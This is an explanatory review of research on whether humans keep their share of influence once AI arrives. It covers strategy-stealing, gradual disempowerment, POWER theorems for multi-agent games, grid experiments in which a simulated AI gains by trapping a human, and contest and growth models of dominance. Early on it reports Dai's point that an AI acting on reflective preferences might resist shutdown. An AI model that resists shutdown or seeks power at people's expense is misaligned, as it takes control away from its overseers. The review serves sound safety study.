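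Dai suspected that Christiano was using "short-term preferences" in two senses. In Christiano's earlier writing, the term covered things like scheduling an appointment or fixing a particular bug, which makes an AI sound safe, but here it also covered acquiring flexible influence, which makes an AI sound competitive. Dai also noticed that an AI acting on someone's reflective preferences might resist being physically shut down if it believed the person would, on reflection, want it to keep running. Christiano granted that people might want to enforce corrigibility in every case for robustness, even where they would not prefer it on reflection.

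The reply answers the chess example, because a player who wants above all to win can ask for that, but it relies heavily on the AI's judgement of what its user would want. Christiano accepted that the AI must still be trying to do the right thing, and thought the main way the approach would fail was if it wasn't. Dai's objection is therefore compatible with Taylor's theorem. It is about whether an AI that people would dare to use could find and carry out the strategy the theorem guarantees.

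*A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* separates finding a strategy from carrying it out. A hedge fund may be unable to copy a rival because the rival keeps its methods secret. Or it may know that the rival trains a machine-learning model on past prices but lack the engineers to build one. The two difficulties overlap, since a fund with the rival's source code and data could manage without the engineers. On this view, research into what happens inside AI systems helps people compete, because it gives them a more detailed description of what to copy.

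### How much the theorems support

A forum post written under the mentorship of the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger argues that Theorems 1 and 2 do little to justify Christiano's assumption in the general setting where he uses it. It notes that Theorem 1 holds only for a very specific type of game, and that Theorem 2 requires a coalition of a certain size that already knows the other players' strategies. The post also expresses doubt that anyone could make the assumption true, since that would require solving a great many other problems first.

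The criticism of the theorems is fair, and *Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games* itself says its good news about aligned AI holds only "under some assumptions".

The forum post nevertheless defends strategy-stealing as an aid to intuition. Success in a game often depends mainly on controlling one resource, and when the way to get more of it is obvious, nobody needs to steal a strategy. It is then useful to ask what that resource is and who can get it faster. Used this way, the assumption is a baseline, but it can't support a forecast that humans will keep 99% of anything.

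### Whom the AI systems serve

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas, Ammann and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their civilisation without any AI seizing it. The economy, the state and culture have served people partly because they depended on people to run. As AI systems take over the work, all three could gradually stop serving human interests, even if each AI system does what its designers intended.

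In the discussion that followed, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt answered with a version of strategy-stealing. He argued that people own capital and that AI will make excellent representation cheap. If everyone has a highly capable AI that faithfully pursues their interests, each person's wealth can grow as fast as anyone else's. People would then keep roughly their initial share of influence without needing to coordinate, at least to the extent that they saved rather than consumed. He made this conditional on alignment coming at little extra cost and on people having physical protection from weapons such as engineered viruses. Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, has credited Greenblatt and others with the related point that AI systems aligned with a person or organisation would at some point start working on the problem of disempowerment on their behalf.

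Critics asked whom these systems would serve. Greenblatt had written that "we" would ask AI systems where each form of government was likely to lead, and would avoid any that left humans powerless. A defender of the paper asked who this "we" was. Companies and governments develop and deploy most AI, and even a chief executive or prime minister often serves an institution more than they control it. An AI perfectly aligned with a ministry may not help the citizens, or even the minister. Greenblatt agreed that aligning every AI to the mission of some organisation would be dangerous, but he found it implausible that shareholders, board members and officials would all let themselves lose power without ever asking for advice.

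An example from the later debate shows how this could happen without any AI disobeying anyone. A rich philanthropist sets up a foundation to advance science and puts AI systems in charge, because humans would be less reliable guardians of its mission. The foundation keeps its patents and reinvests its income. Its wealth is human-aligned in the sense that a human set its purpose, but in the theorem's terms it has left the human coalition, because no living person receives the income or can redirect it, even if the founder has a change of mind.

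Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) is closer to Greenblatt's view. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If they do earn wages, governments can tax them. Davidson concludes that, once alignment is solved, these pressures lead mainly to a concentration of power among a few people. He guesses that the disempowerment of all humans is about ten times less likely than either this concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Theorem 2 does not rule out such a concentration, because it protects the majority coalition as a whole but does not cover how its members divide their share. Humans could keep 99% of the influence while nearly all of them had none.

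Owning capital may also give humans less control over the future than it appears to. Beren Millidge's *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2025) compares humans to the landed aristocracy on the eve of the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats owned most of the capital and ran the political system, yet within one or two centuries they had become minor players because the new wealth came from factories and railways instead of land. Diversifying might not have saved them, since most of the growth was in new firms that outsiders could not easily buy into. A commenter replied that the comparison changes if alignment is competitive. Humans would then be like aristocrats whose share of the capital came with an equal share of the industrialists and workers, all fully dedicated to enriching them, which the real aristocrats never had.

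Kulveit re-examines the premises in *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* (2026), a paper about economic forecasts for a world with AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Property is often just a row in a database, and it lasts only as long as whoever holds power is willing to enforce it. Taylor's theorem needs a fixed number of players, but it is unclear how many there are when AI systems can be copied, split and merged. Much more capable systems might also be able to change what people want, as parents can usually do with a five-year-old just by pointing out consequences, so a faithful representative gives its user little protection if someone else can decide what the user asks for.

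Davidson is more hopeful about persuasion, arguing that people whom AI exploits will visibly do badly and lose status, and that others will copy those who flourish. Kulveit and others answer that culture shapes what people want, and that anonymous accounts run by people with almost no money already influence what some very rich people believe.

People also disagree about whether keeping humans in charge sets a group back once or continually. One participant imagined two groups competing for power, with only one insisting that its AI keep humans in control, and predicted that the other would win. Greenblatt asked why the contest had to be winner-takes-all, and identified the crux as whether this disadvantage, the alignment tax, is perpetual. If two groups start level and one loses 10% of its resources once, but both then grow at the same rate, it keeps about 47% of their combined resources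 indefinitely. If it instead grows by 9% a year while its rival grows by 10%, its share falls to about 29% after 100 years and about 1% after 500.

Giving everyone an AI representative may still not be enough where the outcome depends on collective decisions. If only 1% of people listen to good advice from their AI systems, they can keep their own small share of influence. But a treaty to prevent a reckless race does little if half the relevant parties refuse to join. Davidson, making the best case for the opposing side, adds that a minority that sees what is happening can copy a profitable investment but cannot outvote the majority. If humanity voted on how to use the stars, that minority would lose everything it cared about there.

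For the paper's defenders, much therefore depends on whether collective problems become easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together. Able negotiators might end an arms race that their clients could not. They might also race each other to make binding threats, or refuse a complicated deal for fear of where it would lead. One author admits to being unsure which would happen. Christiano's remedy of stopping a dangerous minority depends on the same thing, because the owners of 99% of the world's resources can stop the owners of the other 1% only if they can agree to do it.

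## The view that agents with unrelated goals become rivals for power

If one AI system wants to prove theorems and another wants to breed orchids, neither loses anything when the other succeeds. The usual reason for expecting conflict anyway is that both need many of the same limited things, such as electricity, computing power and protection against shutdown. These are called instrumental goals because an agent wants them to help it achieve other goals.

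Researchers have tried to make this precise with POWER (capitalized to distinguish it from the everyday sense), a measure of how well an agent can expect to do, averaged over many goals it might have. It is close to what Christiano calls flexible influence, since an agent with high POWER is well placed before it knows what it will want. The main results for several agents are a theorem about constant-sum games and a set of simulations in which a human and an AI share a small grid. The two use different definitions of POWER, and the theorem does not really cover unrelated goals, the case where the simulations are most relevant.

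### POWER for a single agent

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, defined POWER for one agent that moves among a finite number of states. A reward function *R* gives each state a number for how good it is to be there. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less a reward counts for each step the agent has to wait for it. The POWER of a state *s* is then

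POWER(*s*, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ · E[*V*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)],

where *V*(*s*, γ) is the most discounted reward the agent can collect from *s* onwards, and E is an average over the reward functions it might have. Subtracting *R*(*s*) removes the reward for the state the agent is already in, which it can't change. The fraction in front turns the total into an average per step.

Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in a single "off" state has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one such number. An agent that can either stay where it is or move permanently to one other state will choose the better of the two. Its POWER is 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

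Turner and colleagues proved that this pattern is general. Suppose state A offers every possibility that state B does, up to a relabeling of the states, and perhaps others. Among all the ways to reassign any reward function's values to the states, at least as many give A higher POWER than B as give B higher POWER than A.

They conjectured from such results that agents that plan far ahead tend to gather resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". But the theorems model only one agent, and the paper acknowledges that nobody yet formally understood whether, when or why an agent that seeks POWER would take it from others.

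### Adding other players

Jacob Stavrianos, mentored by Alex Turner, set out to fill that gap. *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* (Stavrianos and Turner, 2021) starts with the example of a team project, where how well one member can do depends on whether the others follow that member's orders, sabotage the work or pursue their own goals. Turner had first thought of power as the ability to get one's way despite everyone else's best efforts to prevent it, which amounts to assuming sabotage every time. The post's definition instead takes the other players' strategies as given and measures how well a player could do in response.

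It applies to Bayesian games, in which players have private information about what they want. Such a game has three stages.

1. Each player *i* receives a type *t*ᵢ, which determines its goal. The types come from a joint distribution that everyone knows, but each player sees only its own.
2. The players choose their actions *a*ᵢ at the same time. A strategy σᵢ gives, for each type the player might have, the probability of each action.
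3. Each player receives a payoff *r*ᵢ(*t*, *a*), which can depend on everyone's types and everyone's actions.

Let *f*ᵢ(*t*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ, σ₋ᵢ) be the payoff that player *i* expects if it has type *t*ᵢ and takes action *a*ᵢ while the others follow their strategies, written σ₋ᵢ. Then

POWER(*i*, σ) = E[max *f*ᵢ(*t*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ, σ₋ᵢ)],

where the maximum is over the player's actions and the average is over its types. In words, the player learns its goal, makes the best response to what everyone else is doing, and POWER is how well it does on average.

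The player's own strategy doesn't appear in this formula. POWER measures what was available to the player, so a player who makes a terrible choice has as much POWER as one who makes the best choice.

### Matching pennies

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. A wins if the coins match, and B wins if they differ. The winner gets 1 and the loser 0, so the payoffs always add up to 1. Each player has only one possible goal, so there are no types to average over.

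If both always play heads, A wins every time. A's POWER is 1, because A is already playing the best response to heads. But B's POWER is also 1, because B could win every time by switching to tails. Their POWER adds up to 2, although their payoffs in each round add up to only 1.

| A plays | B plays | A's POWER | B's POWER | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always heads | always heads | 1 | 1 | 2 |
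| always heads | always tails | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| heads or tails at random | always heads | 1 | 1/2 | 3/2 |
| heads or tails at random | heads or tails at random | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

In the last row, each player shows heads half the time, so neither can do better than 1/2. This is the game's only Nash equilibrium, and the total POWER equals the amount the players are competing for.

### The theorem and its proof

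Stavrianos and Turner's theorem generalises the pattern in the table to any Bayesian game whose payoffs always add up to a constant *c*. The players' POWER in such a game adds up to at least *c*, and to exactly *c* if and only if their strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

1. Take any player *i* with any type *t*ᵢ. Its best action pays at least as much as the average over the actions its strategy actually picks, because a maximum is never below an average.
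2. Average both sides over the player's types. The left side becomes POWER(*i*, σ). The right side becomes the payoff the player really expects when everyone follows σ. Call that *u*ᵢ. So POWER(*i*, σ) ≥ *u*ᵢ.
3. Add this up over all the players. Total POWER is at least the sum of the *u*ᵢ.
4. The payoffs add up to *c* in every outcome, so the expected payoffs do too. Total POWER is therefore at least *c*.
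5. The two are equal only if step 1 holds with equality for every player and every type that can occur. That happens when each player's strategy uses only best responses, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium in such a game.

The proof also shows that total POWER exceeds *c* by the sum of what each player could have gained by responding better. When both players always show heads, A could gain nothing by switching and B could gain 1, so total POWER is 1 + 1 = 2.

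The theorem does not determine how the players divide the total. In the earlier contest over computing power, A ended with 0.70 and B with 0.30 once A owned the data centres. Those figures are also their POWER at equilibrium, and they add up to 1, as an even split would.

### Whether power grows scarcer as agents improve

Stavrianos reads the theorem as describing what happens as agents get smarter. Players who make mistakes leave opportunities for others. As players learn to take these opportunities, fewer remain, and total POWER falls towards the fixed amount. Once it reaches that amount, one player can gain POWER only if another loses it. Stavrianos calls this power-scarcity, and compares it to the idea that agents don't fight over resources until they are sufficiently advanced.

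The original contest over computing power fits this reading well. If both systems hold back, each could take 0.75 by pressing, so total POWER is 1.5. The total falls to 1.25 if one system presses and to 1 if both do. Pressing is better whatever the other system does, so each switch to pressing brings the two closer to equilibrium.

Matching pennies fits less well. When both players show heads, B can improve by switching to tails. B then wins every time, but A could now win by switching too, so total POWER is still 2. If the players keep taking turns to make the best response, they cycle through the same outcomes and the total never falls. It falls only when someone becomes less predictable, which can reduce that player's winnings at first. If A starts tossing a coin while B still always plays heads, total POWER falls, but A's winnings also drop from 1 to 1/2. So the theorem supports a narrower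 claim than the one about smarter agents. POWER becomes scarce as players become harder to exploit, and players who get better at beating their current opponent don't always become harder to exploit.

Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher, commented that the result was correct but seemed obvious, because not everyone can win a constant-sum game, so better play by some players leaves less for the rest. Turner replied that he had expected total POWER to be constant in such games however badly people played, and was surprised to find that wrong. He also valued having a proof that used the same notion of power as the single-agent theorems. Shimi reread the post and concluded that Turner's first intuition had treated POWER as a player's prospects of winning, when it is how well the player could do if everyone else kept playing the same way. Shimi had missed that point on first reading, and it left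 him "a bit more excited", though he thought that one theorem was weak support for a new definition.

Shimi's objection is fair to the theorem's conclusion at equilibrium, which follows almost directly from the constant sum. The surplus away from equilibrium is less obvious, and it caused a further disagreement. Daniel Kokotajlo, another commenter, found it strange that a group should have more total power the worse its members play, and suggested measuring each player's share of the total instead. Turner thought this would be misleading because it would make a varying quantity look constant. But the surplus doesn't make the group better off. In matching pennies, the players win 1 between them whatever they do. As they improve, they have less opportunity to profit from each other's mistakes, but the total influence they are dividing stays the same.

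The definition also leaves out the advantage a player gains from commitment in Chicken. POWER holds the other player's strategy fixed, so it does not count the ability to change that strategy. Turner acknowledged this and set it aside as a separate problem.

### Opposed goals and unrelated goals

The theorem's largest limitation is its assumption of a constant sum, which is hard to combine with unrelated goals. Suppose each player's payoff depends on its own goal and on what everyone does, and the players' goals vary independently. If one player's goal changes and everything else stays the same, the other players' payoffs don't change. Since the total is constant, the first player's payoff can't change either, so its goal has no effect on its payoff. A constant-sum game can describe agents that want opposite things, or agents that all want as much as possible of one resource, but it can describe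 a theorem prover and an orchid breeder only if someone has already assumed that each values the shared resource without limit.

The theorem applies when players have opposite rewards. Stavrianos hoped to cover the cases between that extreme and the other, where players have identical rewards, and suspected that with identical rewards every player would have as much POWER as possible. Shared goals do make it possible for everyone to have a lot of POWER at once, but the players still have to coordinate. Suppose two players both win when their coins match, but each tosses at random. Neither can raise its chance of winning above 1/2 by changing only its own play, though by coordinating they could both win every time.

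A reader asked whether one player's gain in power tends to reduce other players' power in games that are not constant-sum. Stavrianos answered that this was a conjecture and that only limiting cases had been proved. A follow-up post, *Analyzing Multiplayer Games using IMPACT*, proposed a second measure of how much a player affects any chosen numerical outcome, in the hope that using both measures would give a fuller picture.

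### A human and an AI on a grid

Edouard Harris and Simon Suo used experiments to study agents with unrelated goals, in a three-part series that ends with Harris and Suo (2022), *Instrumental convergence*. They placed two simulated agents, one representing a human and the other a powerful AI, on a three-by-three grid. At each step, both agents simultaneously moved to a neighbouring cell or stayed put. They could share a cell, so neither could block the other and there were 9 × 9 = 81 joint states.

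They also needed a new definition of POWER. The obvious definition, how well each agent does when both play optimally, would give different answers depending on which Nash equilibrium the agents reached, since a game can have several. They avoided this by training the agents one after the other.

1. Draw a pair of reward functions, one for each agent. Each function gives every joint state a random number between 0 and 1.
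2. Let the human learn the best policy for its rewards while the AI moves at random. At this stage the human treats the AI as part of nature.
3. Freeze the human's policy and let the AI learn the best policy for its own rewards against it.
4. Put the two policies on the grid together, and work out how much reward each agent can expect from each joint state onwards.
5. Average the results over many pairs of reward functions. After the same adjustments as in the single-agent formula, the averages are the two agents' POWER at each joint state.

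The order of training reflects an assumption about learning speed. People learn much faster than evolution changes their surroundings, so nature seems fixed while they adapt to it. A powerful AI might learn so much faster than people that their behavior would seem fixed to it.

In the grid, the human's POWER measures how well the human does with a policy suited to a world without the trained AI. Stavrianos and Turner's version instead measures the best a player could do against the others' current strategies. Part of any loss in the human's POWER therefore comes from the human not adapting to the AI, which the experiment doesn't allow.

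### How closely the goals have to match

Harris and Suo compared two correlations. The first, between the agents' rewards, measures how closely their goals match. The second, between their POWER across the 81 joint states, measures whether positions useful to one agent are also useful to the other.

| Relation between the goals | Correlation of goals | Correlation of POWER |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | 1 | 1 |
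| Partly aligned | about 0.2 | about 0 |
| Independent | 0 | about −0.5 |

When the two agents have identical goals, their POWER must be perfectly correlated, because both receive the same reward at the same time. The human was best off when both agents had many options. Its POWER was slightly higher with the AI in the centre of the grid and the human in a corner (0.9206) than with the positions reversed (0.9139). The AI is more capable and has the same goal, so its freedom of movement is worth more to the human than the human's own.

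When the goals were independent, the human still preferred the centre for itself, but it now had less POWER when the AI was there too. The correlation of about −0.5 means that states that were good for one agent tended to be bad for the other, even though the agents' goals were not opposed. Harris and Suo call this "instrumental misalignment-by-default".

To study goals between the two extremes, the researchers gave the agents identical rewards with some probability and independent rewards otherwise. The correlation between the agents' POWER rose steadily with that probability, reaching zero when the probability was about 0.2. On this grid, some active alignment of the AI's goals was therefore needed just to make the two agents' interests in positions unrelated.

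That figure comes from a mixture in which the AI has exactly the human's goal a fifth of the time and an unrelated one otherwise, so it doesn't mean that an AI must share a fifth of human values. An AI whose goal always partly resembled the human's could behave differently, and Harris and Suo note that the threshold depends heavily on how the goals are mixed. They also warn that correlation is too crude a measure of alignment for real use. Two reward functions can match on most states even when the AI's best state is the human's worst, and an AI that optimises well will move towards that state.

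### A maze, and agents that block each other

Harris and Suo then repeated the experiment with independent goals in a maze with 31 open cells, which gives 961 joint states. They varied how far ahead the agents looked by changing the discount factor. At 0.1, a reward two steps away counts for a hundredth of its value, while at 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for more than a third.

They also added a simple physical interaction by forbidding the agents to occupy the same cell, so an agent in a corridor could block the other. The rule removes the 31 states in which the agents overlap and leaves 930. The table gives the correlation of POWER in each case.

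| | Agents can overlap | Agents block each other |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted (0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted (0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

Blocking, which prevented the agents from occupying the same cell, reduced the conflict between short-sighted agents. Each had fewer moves when the other stood next to it, so both had a reason to keep their distance. One comparison kept the human in the same cell and placed the AI either next to it in a corridor or further away at a junction. When the agents could overlap, the human's POWER was higher with the AI next to it (0.680 against 0.653), because the AI had fewer options in the corridor. With blocking, the human's POWER was higher with the AI at the junction (0.651 against 0.640).

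For far-sighted agents, blocking made the conflict worse. The maze had a dead-end corridor in one corner, and the AI had its highest POWER in the states where it could trap the human inside. This advantage appeared abruptly as the discount factor rose above about 0.9, which surprised the experimenters. Less far-sighted agents gained no visible advantage from the same position.

The results do not show that planning further ahead generally makes agents more hostile. When the agents could overlap, the far-sighted pair had the weaker conflict, at −0.32 against −0.54 for the other pair. When they could block each other, both pairs were at −0.45. Foresight mattered because it let the AI exploit a particular feature of the maze, so its effect depended on whether the world contained such a feature.

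### What the negative correlation measures

On the small grid, the human had less POWER when the AI was well placed, but the AI's POWER hardly depended on where the human was. The AI therefore had almost nothing to gain from putting the human in a corner, even though a negative correlation suggests that each agent would gain by holding the other back. In the maze, the AI did benefit when the human was trapped, which is better evidence for rivalry than the correlation.

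The result also depends on how the experiment assigns rewards. Each agent's rewards depend on both agents' positions, so when the AI moves, the human faces a new set of rewards even without moving. The goals are statistically independent, but each agent still cares where the other one is. If each cared only about its own position and they could pass through each other, neither could affect the other. The human's POWER would depend only on the human's cell and the AI's only on the AI's cell, so the correlation across all 81 combinations would be exactly zero. The conflict on the small grid therefore comes from goals that concern a shared world, and the theorem prover and the orchid breeder would show it only to the extent that each one's actions changed something the other cared about.

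The result is still relevant because such overlap is likely among powerful agents on one planet. But two agents with unrelated preferences about a shared world will often both like some of the same outcomes. With independent random rewards, each joint state has a 4% chance of being worth more than 0.8 to both agents. Among 81 states, there is a 96% chance that at least one is. Two agents that could negotiate would usually be able to go to such a state and stay there. The frozen human can't propose this, and the AI has no reason to look for such a state because it is trained only on its own reward.

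A correlation also doesn't show how much POWER an agent has. The human could be worse off in some states than in others and still have more POWER in every state than it would have alone. Agents can also compete over particular things even when the overall correlation is positive. Harris and Suo give the example of two friends playing Minecraft, a computer game about mining and building. The friends benefit from building together, but only one of them can mine a given block of gold.

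Harris and Suo describe their results as existence proofs based on examples, and say their hundreds of experiments covered only a tiny part of what was possible. In early tests, the AI's behaviour during the human's training affected the results fairly strongly. If the AI followed a fixed routine at that stage instead of moving at random, the human's policy tended to be easier to exploit later. Harris and Suo still think the tendency towards conflict is robust, but would welcome evidence against it.

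### From useful power to taking power

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney defends a limited version of the claim that most agents have reason to seek power, but he doesn't think this makes them rivals. He imagines a group ordering pizza who all like the same toppings, though each would go along with anything another member suggested. Each member can therefore get the group to order any pizza, without reducing anyone else's power to do the same. Power becomes at least partly rivalrous when agents want different things and won't give way, because an agent can then be sure of getting what it wants only if the others can't prevent it. Tarsney leaves open exactly when seeking power means disempowering others.

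Two beginners at chess have a surplus of POWER, as the pizza group does, but they would lose it with practice, because each wants to win and will learn to stop the other. The pizza group needn't lose its surplus this way, because its members give way on purpose. Whether greater intelligence makes power scarce therefore depends on whether agents leave each other power because they lack skill or because they are willing to.

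The philosopher David Thorstad objects to an earlier step in the argument. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he argues that even if power would help an agent achieve its goals, it doesn't follow that the agent will pursue power, let alone do so regardless of the harm to others. Most people would find more money useful, but few would rob a bank even if they were sure to get away with it, because they also care about other people and fairness. Anyone who predicts catastrophe on these grounds has to show that AI systems would lack such concerns, or that their other goals would outweigh them.

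Thorstad applies this to Turner and colleagues' conjecture about taking resources from others. An agent that wants to keep its options open might have reason to leave humans alone, since a world without them would have fewer agents to interact with. Even if disempowering them did preserve options, the agent would have to value those options enough to accept the harm to humans. In the grid experiment, concern for the human would be part of the AI's reward function. The case of independent goals omits that concern by design, so the experiment shows what might happen without it, but not how likely an AI is to lack it.

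A more recent experiment found that one agent can reduce another's power without having that as a goal. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) built grids with three agents: a user, an assistant trained to help the user, and a bystander with separate goals. The assistant could move boxes, which could block the other two agents. The researchers measured empowerment, which is how much an agent's actions affect the later state of the world, and compared the trained assistant with a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random. Depending on the conditions, the bystander lost empowerment in 27% to 96% of the generated grids.

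On identical layouts, the rate varied widely with the objective the assistant was trained on, and a more capable assistant did not always do more harm. The layout alone therefore did not determine whether the bystander lost out. This fits Thorstad's emphasis on what agents value, although the bystander suffered even when the assistant's goal was simply to help someone else. Here too, the user and the bystander followed fixed policies, so neither could respond strategically to the assistant.

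### Whether trained systems want their rewards

In the grid, an agent's goal and its reward function are the same thing. On his website's copy of the multi-agent post, Turner now warns that treating reward functions as goals can seriously damage one's understanding of how AI works. During training, a reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. A system trained with a certain reward may end up pursuing a different goal, or may not have one stable goal.

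The warning matters when someone applies the theorem or the grid experiments to a real AI. Knowing which reward a developer used is not enough to predict which positions the trained system would find useful. And if training favours some goals over others, an average over random reward functions is a poor guide to the system's likely goals. The theorem itself is unaffected, because its payoffs can stand for whatever the players actually want. The experiments also remain valid as simulations, because Harris and Suo calculated policies that were optimal for each reward function, so their agents behaved exactly as if reward were their goal.

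### A dominant AI and a fixed opponent

The most serious limitation of the grid experiments for a world with several AI systems is that only one system in them can adapt. Harris and Suo say that their AI strictly dominates the human in speed of learning. In discussion with readers, they conceded that the definition isn't much use for analyzing a game of chess between roughly equal players, and that it suits the extreme case better than the period leading up to it. The AI can also learn against the human's actual policy, so the experiments don't cover agents that are unsure what the other will do. One reader worried that even two agents with identical goals might start gathering resources and protecting themselves if neither could tell what the other wanted. Harris and Suo agreed that they couldn't answer this with their model.

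Two AI systems that learned at similar speeds would each adapt to the other. If one tried to trap the other in a corridor, the other could learn to stay out of it or to threaten something in return. A policy that worked against an opponent that didn't learn might then be worthless. Tarsney also expects the general argument about power to predict less in such a world. If an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, almost any goal gives it a reason to try. In a world like the present one, where even the most powerful individuals can't hope for that, seeking power is risky and means giving up other things the agent may want.

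Experiments with two adapting agents suggest that relative strength affects whether they become rivals. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) describes pairs of simulated agents that are mechanically coupled, so that each one's movements affect the other. Each agent chose the actions that gave it the most empowerment, a measure of control, with no shared objective or explicit coordination. A dominance hierarchy formed when one agent was stronger, but the agents cooperated when their strengths were comparable. They did so even though they sought control for its own sake, which should make them more prone to rivalry than agents that want it only as a means.

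## The view that a small lead grows into dominance

Even under rules that treat everyone alike, a 60:40 split could turn into something close to total control. The larger side may win a greater share of contests than its share of resources, it may grow faster because it is larger, or it may be able to disable its rivals before they can defend themselves. Each of these possibilities depends on disputed assumptions.

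### Contests that favour the larger side

A contest success function is a formula that turns the resources rivals commit into each one's chance of winning or share of the prize. The best-known one is named after the economist Gordon Tullock. If one side commits *x* and the other commits *y*, the first side gets

*x*ᵞ/(*x*ᵞ + *y*ᵞ).

The exponent γ sets how decisive a difference in resources is. With a 60:40 split, the results are as follows.

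| γ | Leader's chance or share |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55% |
| 1 | 60% |
| 3 | 77% |
| 10 | 98% |

The game is symmetric and unit-sum for every value of γ, so a contest can satisfy both of these conditions in Taylor's theorem and still give the leader anywhere from just over half of the total to nearly all of it.

*Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (de Miguel-Arribas, Sun and colleagues, 2025) explains how γ affects the incentive to fight. Suppose a leader with 60 units faces a rival with 40, and the winner takes everything. At γ = 1, the leader expects to end with 60, so it gains nothing on average by fighting. At γ = 3 it expects 77. At γ = 0.5 it expects only 55, so the poorer side gains on average from a fight. Earlier work on war used values above 1 for conventional warfare and below 1 for guerrilla warfare. The right value for a contest between AI systems is hard to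 determine, and a price war and a cyberattack would probably need different ones.

A leader's advantage also depends on whether there is one prize or many. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (Paarporn and Marden, 2026) surveys Colonel Blotto games, in which two players divide limited resources among several contests and whoever commits more to a contest wins it outright. In a simplified version called General Lotto, where players have to keep to their budgets only on average, a leader with resources *X* facing a rival with *Y* gets 1 − *Y*/(2*X*) of the total value, or 67% for a 60:40 split. Although each contest is winner-takes-all, the leader gets less than it would from one contest at γ = 3. The weaker player gives up some contests to concentrate on others, and the leader can't predict which ones or be strong in all of them. The formula also approximates the ordinary Blotto game well once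 there are about ten contests.

Paarporn and Marden describe another check on the leader, which arises when two players each face the same opponent in separate contests. In some cases, one player can give resources to the other and both do better, because the opponent shifts its effort towards the player that received the resources and away from the one that gave them.

### When winners carry their gains forward

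A 60:40 split may not last if the contests repeat. Suppose each side stakes half of what it has and the winner takes the loser's stake. The leader then ends with either 80 or 30. At γ = 1 it wins 60% of the time, so it expects 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 30 = 60, which is what it started with. At γ = 3 it expects about 69.

Even at γ = 1, the actual shares keep changing. Over a long enough series, one side ends up with nearly everything. The leader has a 60% chance of being that side, because its expected share stays at 60%. This is consistent with Theorem 2, which covers only expected shares.

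*Winners Take All* (2024) uses a model without chance, in which the stronger of any two connected agents takes resources from the weaker. The rate of transfer rises with the resources of both, and total resources stay fixed. The paper proves that the agents divide into winners, which keep positive amounts, and losers, whose resources shrink to zero. This result is close to an assumption of the model, since a weaker agent never takes resources from a stronger one.

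Resources can also become concentrated without much fighting. *Accumulation of individual fitness or wealth as a population game* (2017) describes a game like Chicken in which richer players are more likely to win a fight. When one player is much richer than the other, the only equilibrium is for the rich player to take the prize and the poor player to yield. When their wealth is similar, the game has the same three equilibria as Chicken, including one in which the poorer player takes the prize. A modest lead therefore doesn't determine who takes the prize, but a player with a large enough lead can keep taking prizes unopposed.

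De Miguel-Arribas and colleagues got a less expected result when they simulated 10,000 agents on a square grid, where each agent interacted with its four neighbours. Cooperators produced wealth when they met each other, defectors exploited cooperators, and fighters staked part of their resources in Tullock contests. Agents tended to copy richer neighbours, and every agent lost a tenth of its resources each round.

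With γ at 0.45, fighters could survive alongside cooperators if agents staked more than about 40% of their resources. Their numbers peaked at a stake of about 80%, beyond which heavier losses outweighed the gains. When γ rose above about 0.6, fighters died out however much they staked, including at γ values of 1.5, 2.5 and 5. Cooperators had the advantage because they were richer on average and the contest favoured richer agents.

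The simulations tracked which strategies survived, not how unequal the agents became. Still, they give reason not to assume that decisive contests reward aggression. Such contests reward whoever has more resources, and in this model agents got more by producing them. Fighters and cooperators coexisted only when agents gradually lost resources. Without that loss, competitive agents could accumulate resources without limit.

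### Growth that speeds up with size

Suppose A has 0.6 units of resources and B has 0.4. If both grow exponentially at the same rate, A keeps 60% of the total, however high that rate is.

If larger stocks grow at higher rates, the largest stock's share increases. The simplest equation for this is d*x*/d*t* = *x*², in which a stock's proportional growth rate equals its size. A stock that starts at *x*₀ reaches *x*₀/(1 − *x*₀*t*) at time *t*.

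| Time | A | B | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 60% |
| 1 | 1.50 | 0.67 | 69% |
| 1.5 | 6.00 | 1.00 | 86% |
| 1.6 | 15.00 | 1.11 | 93% |

Here B's share of the total falls from 40% to 14% by *t* = 1.5, even though A takes nothing from B and B's resources more than double.

According to the equation, A's stock becomes infinite shortly before *t* = 1.7. No real stock can become infinite, so something has to slow the growth before then, and A's final share depends heavily on when that happens. If growth slows to exponential at *t* = 1, A's share stops rising at 69%.

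Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, applies an equation of the same form to national economies. Forethought is a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. Davidson uses artificial general intelligence (AGI) to mean AI that can automate both mental and physical work. A country with AGI could spend its output on creating more labour, which would produce more output, and so on. Growth might then accelerate, though Davidson notes that most economists don't expect AGI to speed growth up much. If it did accelerate, a leading country could come to produce more than 99% of the world's output without attacking anyone.

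Davidson then weighs several objections, the simplest of which is trade. Countries that trade extensively grow as one economy, so the largest country can't pull ahead if the others form a bigger bloc. Under the equation above, if three countries start with 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 and each grows separately, the largest has 48% of the total at *t* = 1.5. Its share is 14% if the two smaller ones merge their economies.

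A country would therefore need more than half of world output before it could outgrow the rest. The United States produces about a quarter, and together with its allies already produces more than half. Davidson thinks the United States could pass half on its own if it led on AI, and points out that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution.

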